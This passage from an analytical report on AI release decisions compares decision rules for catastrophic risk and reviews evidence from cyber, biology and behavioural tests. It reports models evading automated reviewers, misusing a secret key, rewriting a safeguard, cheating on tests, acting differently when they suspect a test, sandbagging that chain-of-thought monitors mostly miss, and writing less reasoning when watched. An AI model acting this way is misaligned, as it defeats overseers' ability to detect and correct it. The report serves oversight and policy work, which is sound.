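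In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes two people who accept two principles, total welfare and equality, but weight them differently and so disagree about which society is better. Rawls thinks that rational discussion ends if nobody can give reasonable criteria for the weights. Two of the company's directors could agree on every figure in the invented case and still disagree about release, if one valued the harm of a rejection at £50 and the other at £500. Another safety test would not settle their disagreement, but the directors could examine what happens to rejected applicants and ask them how serious the harm is.

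### When the estimates are uncertain

The 0.13%, 0.06% and 0.035% are best estimates. Suppose the company can be 95% confident only that the combined chance is below 0.6% for public release, 0.2% for vetted access and 0.08% for internal use. If the proof-first rule requires 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.1%, it allows only internal use.

Better evidence alone could get vetted access approved, because the best estimate for vetted access, 0.06%, is already below the limit. For public release, it would help only if it showed that the 0.13% estimate was too high. Otherwise the company would need stronger safeguards.

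The net-benefit rule can approve an option that the proof-first rule rejects on the same evidence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that vetted access carries a risk of about 0.044% and a 10% chance that it carries a risk of 0.2%. The average risk is 0.06%, so the expected number of deaths is still 0.6. But the company is only 90% confident that the risk is below 0.1%, which is not enough under the proof-first rule.

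### Priority rules and the worst case

Internal use has the lowest chance of misuse and of losing control, and the fewest wrongful rejections. A company that gives strict priority to minimising any one of these harms therefore chooses internal use and never considers the next harm on its list. The order of the list and the number of lives saved make no difference. If the company could also delete the model, strict priority for preventing either catastrophic misuse or loss of control would require deleting it.

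If the limit on loss of control is 0.045% instead, public release fails because its risk is 0.05%, while vetted access and internal use pass. The company then compares the net benefit of these two options and chooses vetted access, which saves 1.9 lives, compared with 0.15 for internal use.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) distinguishes three ways to give absolute priority to avoiding a harm when nobody knows whether an action will cause it. Each gives a different answer in this case.

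| How the priority applies | Result |
|---|---|
| It rules out any chance of the harm above zero | All three options fail |
| It applies only when the harm is certain | It never applies, and net benefit favours public release |
| It applies above a threshold, here 0.045% | Public release fails, and net benefit favours vetted access |

Huemer finds all three unsatisfactory. A threshold is unsatisfactory because it can allow each of two actions but forbid doing both. If the company gave vetted users two such models, each with an independent 0.04% chance of escaping control, both would pass, but the chance that at least one escaped would be almost 0.08%. Criminal courts face the same problem. Each conviction may seem justified without absolute certainty of guilt, but over time the courts will almost certainly punish an innocent person.

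A regulator could apply the limit to all of a company's models together. The second model would then fail only because the first came earlier, which seems arbitrary but does limit the total risk. In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations if their supporters make better use of decision theory. A chance of 3 in 10,000 that 1,000 people will die is probably too large to ignore, even under a rule that ignores extremely small chances.

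Maximin compares only the worst outcomes. Under any of the three options, both catastrophes could happen in the same year and kill 2,000 people in total, so the rule can't rank the options. If the company treated the lives saved as certain and subtracted them, the worst outcome would be a net 1,996 deaths for public release, 1,997.5 for vetted access and 1,999.5 for internal use. Maximin would then favour public release, the option most likely to end in catastrophe.

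### When the risks are connected

Adding the two chances gives a good approximation if the catastrophes are independent. Under public release, both would then happen in the same year only about once in 2.5 million years. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that misuse and loss of control are not mutually exclusive and not necessarily independent. For example, a criminal might misuse an AI agent that then escapes the criminal's control. A combined figure has to account for this overlap, which the paper does not try to estimate.

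Suppose that the two chances stay the same but every loss-of-control catastrophe under public release coincides with a misuse catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 0.13% to 0.08%, so public release would meet a 0.1% limit on the chance of any catastrophe. But expected deaths stay at 1.3, because 2,000 people would die with a 0.05% chance and 1,000 with a 0.03% chance. A joint limit should therefore apply to expected deaths or to the expected number of catastrophes.

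Two catastrophes at once might also kill more people than the same two in different years, because together they would overwhelm hospitals and emergency services. If the catastrophes overlapped as much as possible under every option, and a double catastrophe killed more than about 4,700 people, vetted access would save more lives on balance than public release.

One event can also trigger another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of misuse that corrupts a model's training and so makes it misaligned. Suppose half of all misuse catastrophes set off a loss-of-control catastrophe that the company had not included in its estimates.

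| With triggered catastrophes added | Public release | Vetted access | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.0325% |
| Expected deaths | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.375 |
| Net lives saved | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.125 |

Vetted access now exceeds the 0.045% limit on loss of control, so only internal use is allowed. It would exceed it if more than a quarter of misuse catastrophes had this effect. Under the net-benefit rule, public release still saves the most lives, but its lead has shrunk to 0.5 lives, so a rejection worth more than 1/32,000 of a life would change the result.

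Safeguards can fail together as well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, so nine of the techniques add nothing. They also compared seven real techniques for aligning AI systems and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses.

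Suppose the misuse estimates in the invented case assume that two safeguards each fail against one attacker in ten, and that they fail independently, so both fail against one in 100. If 60% of the attackers who defeat the first safeguard also defeat the second, both fail against six in 100, and the misuse risks are six times as high as estimated.

| With safeguards that fail together | Public release | Vetted access | Internal use only |
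|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a misuse catastrophe | 0.48% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Expected deaths | 5.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Net lives saved | −1.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The net-benefit rule now favours vetted access. The separate limits of 0.1%, which originally allowed public release, now allow only internal use. Neither safeguard has become less reliable on its own, so a company that tested them one at a time would not notice the problem.

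When an accident requires several human errors, NRC suggests that analysts assume a joint probability of at least 1 in 100,000 unless they have studied in detail how the errors might be connected. Otherwise, they could multiply two 1 in 1,000 chances and get 1 in a million, even if the same tired operator could make both errors.

Yearly figures can miss connections that develop slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that different harms can compound and gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover. For example, repeated cyberattacks might leave a hospital less able to cope with an epidemic years later. The company's estimates would then be too low for later years, even if they were accurate for the first year.

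### The inputs that decide the result

Some of the inputs could change a great deal without affecting the decision, while a small change in others would reverse it.

| Input | Value in the case | Change that alters the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by public release | 4 | Below 3.2, net benefit favours vetted access |
| Misuse risk under public release | 0.08% | At 0.05% or less, public release meets the joint limit; above 0.16%, net benefit favours vetted access |
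| Deaths in each catastrophe | 1,000 | Above about 2,140, net benefit favours vetted access; above about 4,170, every option costs more lives than it saves |
| Limit on loss of control, followed by net benefit | 0.045% | At 0.05% or more, public release wins; below 0.04%, only internal use passes |
| Upper bound for vetted access | 0.2% | Below 0.1%, vetted access passes the proof-first rule |

The death toll is probably the least certain of these. Few people could say with confidence whether a future catastrophe would kill 1,000 people or 3,000, yet the net-benefit rule favours public release at 1,000 deaths and vetted access at 3,000. The company chooses the limit on loss of control rather than estimating it, and moving that limit by 0.01 percentage points in either direction changes the result. It therefore matters a lot that the company sets the limit in advance, as Koessler and colleagues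 recommend.

Vetted access does well under several rules partly because the invented figures make it much safer than public release while keeping most of the benefit. If vetting reduced the misuse risk only to 0.07%, the combined chance would be 0.11%, and vetted access would also exceed the joint limit.

Internal use saves only half a life a year. If its combined risk were at the upper bound of 0.08%, it would cause 0.8 expected deaths, and the company would do better not to use the model at all, even though internal use looks cautious because it passes every limit.

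## Whether the risks can be measured well enough to decide

In the invented case, moving the limit on loss of control by 0.01 percentage points changed the decision. No developer can estimate the chance of a real catastrophe that precisely. Testers can count how often a model breaks into a simulated network, ignores an instruction or marks down an applicant, but someone then has to judge what the count implies about harm outside the test. That judgment requires much less extrapolation for discrimination than for the other two risks.

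### Break-ins to a simulated company network

The best-known test of cyber misuse is "The Last Ones", in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a 32-step attack without human help. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, and that setting off alarms carried no penalty.

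In spring 2026, AISI ran the test ten times on each model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the first results, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher ones soon afterwards. The last column below shows the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, based on each result.

| Model | Complete attacks | Compatible true rate |
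|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The ranges are wide because ten runs is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 3% would still succeed at least twice in ten runs about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 56% would succeed no more than twice about 2% of the time. A result of 2 in 10 therefore can't rule out much between those rates. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either side of 20% would take roughly 250 runs. The 60% success rate that Anterola and colleagues used in their dollar estimate of cyber harm comes from the last row of the table.

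The two results for Mythos Preview also caused confusion about which model was better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some testers had an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gave its selected partners a much stronger one. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one may therefore approve a model that nobody has tested.

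Even a precise success rate in the simulation would not measure the chance that a real attack succeeds. Anterola and colleagues call the simulation the best public proxy for the abilities that companies' cyber thresholds describe, but not a direct estimate of how often criminals would succeed.

### Why the computing budget changes the answer

A model works through a long task by writing out reasoning and commands, which testers count in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones and found that models would probably do better with more. It allowed only 2.5 million on its set of shorter hacking tasks so that it could compare models over time. Without that limit, the newest models solved so many of these tasks that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle.

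A finding that a model cannot complete an attack applies only up to the budget the testers gave it. A petty criminal might give up after spending $100, while a state could pay for a thousand attempts. A developer that sets a capability threshold should specify both the task and a budget that matches the attackers it worries about.

Results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the two models in the table then exceeded that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, a test run six months before release would understate the task length at release by a factor of about 2.4. AISI is cautious about these figures because only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more.

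By December the original network had become too easy to be much of a test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

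Different testers can also get different results from the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official version. The security company Irregular tested Astra and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two used different targets and methods, and OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. Irregular's failures don't show that Astra lacks an ability, because one success under other conditions is enough to prove otherwise.

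High scores can mislead as well. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. On a similar internal test that used only flaws disclosed after its training data ended, it succeeded 31.5% of the time. The two tests score partial progress differently, but OpenAI thinks the public score may be inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

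Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, so testers measure parts of the work instead. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80% based on experts' answers. Astra answered 63% correctly but refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts every refusal as correct to get a cautious upper bound, which raises the score to 90%. Astra passed the threshold on this test and two of the other three, so OpenAI treats it as High for biology.

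Tests for the Critical level are less settled. OpenAI set thresholds for several of these tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says more than once that choosing a number was difficult. It is also retiring a protein test, partly because some versions of the model used the name of a computer setting to infer how many correct answers to expect.

A randomised trial tests more directly whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

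This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but so few people finished in either group that the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about four-fifths or nearly tripling it. The AI group also did better on some individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial also can't show how much a late-2026 model would help. Recruiting novices and supervising them in a laboratory takes months, so companies will usually have replaced the model by the time a trial like this is finished. The written tests are quick enough to run on a new model, but they leave out the hands-on work, which may be the hardest part. The trial's participants were beginners. A trained biologist might gain more from a model, or almost nothing because they already know what it would tell them.

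### Whether Astra obeys restrictions

To assess the risk of loss of control, testers have to measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tasks in which breaking a rule would help them finish.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past an access error or a content warning | 64% | 19% |
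| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software, without extra rules on when to ask permission | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Astra was also more honest. On coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a separate test by Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

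OpenAI then replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, while another model simulated the computer's responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour, meaning something a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard so that it could install unreviewed code.

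These results are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in the situations OpenAI tested, but much weaker evidence about other situations. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The estimated rate therefore ranges from zero in OpenAI's hacking test to 12% in the first version of AISI's.

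### Cheating rates across models

Cheating in tests matters here because the agents in the summer 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had been working on hacking problems they could not solve. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five sometimes tried shortcuts or prohibited actions instead of solving the task (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

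In 475 runs per model, Mythos Preview cheated least often (7.8%) and GPT-5.4 most often (14.1%). GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6%, though chance could explain the gap between it and GPT-5.4. However, Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. Models from the same company can also behave very differently. In OpenAI's runs, Sol attacked the off-limits system more than half the time, while Astra never did. A regulator could reasonably conclude from such tests that a model with a 50% rate is less trustworthy than one with a 1% rate, but should be more cautious about ranking two models at 8% and 12%, or treating any of these figures as the rate in ordinary use.

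Asking a model whether it tried to cheat is not a reliable check. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Models that recognise a test

Any test of behaviour is less informative if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Suppose a model would break a serious rule in 1% of real cases but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will see a rate of 0.1%. Running more tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1%.

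OpenAI's Astra often mentions in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, that it might be in a test. It did so in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days with the model, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview also considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, and more often in the scenarios closest to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

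OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better record. After it removed the coding tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it misses cases in which a model suspects a test without writing that down.

Awareness of being tested could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra frequently considered that AISI's network might be simulated, which it was. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the 60 attacks are little evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But AISI warns that models from other companies have mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation and then acted outside their instructions. A model that makes this mistake is dangerous even if it would never knowingly attack a real system.

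### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers partly rely on a model's chain of thought to find out why it did something. This works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters, and OpenAI reports that Astra does so less than Sol.

In one test, models had to control some feature of their reasoning, for example by writing in alternating capitals or thinking about something else. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol.

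The most worrying result concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. Uncertainty about loss of control therefore makes the risk of misuse uncertain too, because a low score on a biology test is reassuring only if the model was trying.

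Astra was following instructions in these experiments, and OpenAI found no sign that it can hide long, complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Monitors that also saw the model's actions caught every attack in the repeat of the off-limits hacking test. But Astra wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI mentioned that a monitor was reading it, even without being told to hide anything. In some successful attacks, it wrote none.

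This complicates the comparison with Sol. OpenAI used a monitor that judged the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks, so some of the fall in flags could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. The difficulty is that a model with good aims and a model that hides bad ones would both score zero. The direct tests of actions make similar caution reasonable but give no evidence that Astra is hiding anything.

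### Bias in hiring and lending

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five widely used models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' apparent race and sex assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. At a typical hiring cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chance of getting the job by about one to three percentage points.

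How much a three-point gap matters depends on the share of applicants an employer interviews. If it interviews 50% of one group and 47% of another, the ratio is 0.94, which easily passes the four-fifths guideline. If it interviews 5% of one group and 2% of the other, the ratio is 0.40, which fails it.

Test results also depend on the instructions given to the model. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave models real mortgage applications in which they had varied the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. When the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions, the gap in approvals almost disappeared. A developer that tested with this instruction would find little bias, even if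 a bank using the model without it could turn away thousands of people unfairly.

Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the size of the bias may have changed, but the tests would be easy to repeat. A developer needs about 10,000 applications per group to reliably detect a gap between 50% and 48%, and a model can score them in hours. OpenAI's main evaluations of Astra cover hacking, biology, deception, health advice and the protection of teenagers, but not hiring or lending. Bias in those decisions is the easiest of the risks to measure, but the longest safety document about the model doesn't cover it.

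### Counting frequent harms and estimating rare ones

An auditor can measure a model's bias from the thousands of decisions an employer makes with it, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. A regulator would need about 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that a system's yearly chance of causing one is below 0.1%.

Testers can try to get around this by counting smaller failures. None of Astra's 54,218 replayed tasks received the most serious flag, for misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan. If the monitor misses nothing and the tasks are typical, the true rate is probably below 1 in 18,000. A service that handles a million such tasks a day could still have up to about 55 of these failures daily. Nobody knows how many of them, if any, would lead to a catastrophe.

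The other approach is to multiply estimates for each step towards a disaster, but this also multiplies their uncertainties. If a success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, and the number of attempts and the damage are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the highest estimate of harm is almost 2,000 times the lowest. Jackson and colleagues write that most research on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative and has few methods for assigning probabilities to its scenarios. They describe one framework that places risks in broad bands and records the assumptions behind each. This seems to show the uncertainty more honestly than a single percentage does, although it will not settle the decision if a band extends both above and below the limit.

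### What the rules can do with this evidence

Separate limits work best when they refer to abilities. A successful attack on Zero Energy is clear evidence that a model has exceeded a limit, and people can act on it without agreeing on the probability of disaster. Showing that a model remains below the limit is harder, because a larger budget or a more skilled tester might get a different result. A company that uses this rule should treat an unsuccessful attack as only weak evidence that the model is below the limit, and as even weaker evidence if the model may have deliberately underperformed.

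Missing estimates are the biggest problem for the summed-harm rule, which needs the probability and size of every serious harm. The evidence gives rough figures only for discrimination and ordinary cybercrime.

Comparisons are easier than absolute estimates, which somewhat helps supporters of the net-benefit rule. Hong and colleagues measured what AI added beyond internet access, and OpenAI ran the same tests on Astra and Sol. Many of a test's flaws affect both sides of a comparison and partly cancel out. They don't cancel if one model recognises tests more often or reveals less of its reasoning, which is the case with Astra and Sol. The rule also requires the company to measure benefits, which none of these tests does.

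If the proof-first rule requires the chance of catastrophe to be very low, current evidence could not justify giving everyone a model that might cause a catastrophe if people lost control of it. The evidence could support a narrower claim, for example that an agent with no internet access will stay inside one system for a month while people watch its actions.

Estimates of the risk of losing control of an AI system are the least reliable, which is a problem for those who would put that harm first. They can reply that a harm is no less important because it is hard to measure, but they can't use small differences between test scores to decide which version of a model is safer. Companies also can't use measurement problems as an excuse for leaving discrimination out of their limits.

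### Results that could change the decision

To measure discrimination, employers and lenders could keep records of the model's recommendations and let auditors compare outcomes between groups. A developer could then learn whether its paired tests predict what happens to real applicants.

A larger biology trial with current models would help most in measuring misuse risk. If 6% of novices finish the tasks without AI, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Cyber tests would be more informative with active defenders, at least dozens of runs, and results at several budgets. Records of how often criminals try to use AI and fail would fill the largest gap in the estimates of harm.

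Evidence about loss of control has to come partly from real use. People will have better reason to trust the tests if serious misbehaviour is as rare over many months of use as it was in testing, according to monitors that don't depend on the chain of thought. AISI is studying whether Astra's belief that a network is fake influences its attacks, and OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. If this work showed that models behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test, it would answer one of the strongest objections to the current evidence. The tests would still cover only the kinds of failure that someone had thought to look for.

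## Whether restricting access lowers the total risk

In 2019, OpenAI released its text-writing model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, because it feared that people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news and spam. Restricted access has since become the usual compromise for a powerful model. The company keeps some of the benefits and income, and most of the people who would misuse the model can't use its dangerous functions. But a restriction can leave other risks unchanged or make them worse, so the total risk may not fall.

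### The limited releases of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to technology and cybersecurity companies it had picked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to restrict a new model this way and attributes the decision to fears about the model's hacking skills. Misuse was therefore the deciding risk. Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so the decision fits the net-benefit rule better than separate limits. The restriction let defenders use the model to repair their software while keeping it from most criminals. The Frontier Model Forum tells its members to weigh such benefits to defenders when they choose cyber safeguards.

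OpenAI already had a pilot programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and in June it gave vetted security companies and researchers a more permissive version of its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

OpenAI followed a written threshold with Astra. When it rated the model Critical on 1 September, it said that Astra's hacking ability could do severe harm if an attacker used it or if the model broke into systems without anyone's permission. OpenAI therefore considered both misuse and loss of control, but as risks from a single capability. It began releasing Astra to selected organisations two days later and promised paying users access within days.

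According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version of Astra refuses advanced security work, such as writing a program that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. A small group of testers got these functions first, and OpenAI planned to offer them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This fits the separate-limits rule, because one threshold triggered extra safeguards and OpenAI released the model once it judged them sufficient. The company had also partly followed the proof-first rule in August when, simply because it could not rule out the Critical level, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

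On 30 September, Google announced a model for coding, office work and cyber defence in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The model would reach the public "soon", but until then only members of the Fairwind Program could use it. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes Fairwind as a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google planned to give Fairwind members and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails. Meanwhile, Google would strengthen the public version's safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

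The wait lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, and Google expanded Fairwind to hundreds more partners, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Misuse was again the deciding risk. The delay looks like a mild form of the proof-first rule, since the public had to wait until Google was satisfied with the safeguards. But Google judged its own evidence, and the people with the least restricted version did not have to wait.

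Anthropic turned the temporary arrangement into a permanent one by selling one model under two names. On 1 September it launched Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for hand-picked organisations (*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, 2026). On 9 November it did the same with the next version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2. The split deals with misuse, and it fits the net-benefit rule because each group's access depends on how much good it could do with the blocked functions. It does much less to prevent loss of control, since the underlying model is the same.

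### The model that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in which the risk of losing control of a model decided whether it was released. The company had planned to release this successor in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model also failed to tell people what it had and hadn't done.

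Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. Beaumont (2026), in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, likewise reports that the new version had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The same persistence makes an agent both more useful and harder to control. An agent that meets a locked file might find another legitimate source or a way around the lock.

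The trade-off sounds like the net-benefit rule, but the decision looks more like a separate limit, because one kind of failure was enough to stop a model that was otherwise ready for launch. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for deception, so outsiders could not have read the standard the model failed in advance. They can't tell whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to its next model or to one with more valuable new abilities.

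Cancelling the release also didn't remove the model from OpenAI's own computers. Davis (2026), summarizing the *Wall Street Journal*'s report in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, says OpenAI would use the same base model for further research.

| Decision | Deciding risk | What the company held back | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Misuse | The whole model, from everyone outside a chosen group | Net-benefit |
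| GPT-6 Astra, September | Misuse and loss of control, both through hacking | The strongest cyber functions | Separate limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Loss of control | The whole model, from all customers | Separate limits, with no published limit |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September to October | Misuse | The whole model, from the public for 13 days | Proof-first, briefly |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | Misuse | Some cyber and biology functions | Net-benefit |

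No company appears to have given discrimination as a reason for any of these decisions. OpenAI's list of seven things people should know about Astra's safety ranged from its hacking skills to its treatment of users under 18, but did not include discrimination. The companies' safety frameworks mostly leave it out too. For example, the capability levels in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* cover misuse, AI research and misalignment, but not discrimination.

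The restrictions may have reduced discrimination by accident. A model that only security companies can use will screen very few job applicants. But that protection ends at general release, and nobody involved in the decision has to check whether the model is ready.

### What restriction can do about misuse

A developer can restrict who uses a model or what the model will do. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen companies, so a criminal first had to get an account. Anyone who pays can use the standard version of OpenAI's Astra, which still has the ability to hack. OpenAI relies on the model to refuse hacking requests and on other software to catch the ones it fails to refuse.

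These refusals have improved. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also adds automated filters and refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. These measures are probably enough to stop a casual criminal. But a patient attacker can keep rewording a request, so restricting who can use the model gives more protection against the attackers of most concern.

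Restriction can also give defenders time. Zorz reports that Argon found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide, and that earlier frontier models had missed this flaw, which could expose sensitive personal information. If criminals had received the model on the same day as defenders, they could have used it to look for the same flaw.

How much time defenders need depends on how quickly they can repair flaws. Suppose vetted defenders can repair half of the remaining serious flaws every four weeks. If they start with 1,000, about 725 remain after 13 days and 125 after 12 weeks. At that rate, a delay as short as Argon's would leave most of the flaws unrepaired, although defenders had by then been using other strong models for months.

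After a flaw is found, someone still has to repair it, and each hospital has to install the repair. Google did not name the hospital software or say whether anyone had repaired it. A repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, and recent models are good at turning known flaws into working attacks. A head start for defenders should therefore last until most users have installed the repairs, which for hospitals could be months after the first discovery.

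A company can also reverse a restricted release more easily, since it has to close, say, 500 accounts rather than take a popular product away from millions of people. It may learn something from those 500 accounts too, but a small trial can easily miss a rare failure. If a model takes a dangerous, unauthorised action once in every million tasks, and 500 testers each give it 20 tasks a day for 30 days, there is only about a 26% chance that the action will occur during the trial.

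The testers may not resemble the public either. Security professionals write careful instructions and watch for strange behaviour, while an ordinary user might leave an agent running overnight. New products also change how people use a model. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to its safety document to cover Dots, always-on agents that run on the model. A company that widens access in stages should therefore decide on each new function separately, as it would for a new group of users.

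### Stolen accounts and models that catch up

A vetted user can sell access, lose a password or hire someone dishonest. Each account is also more dangerous than one in a public service, because vetted users often get a version with fewer safeguards.

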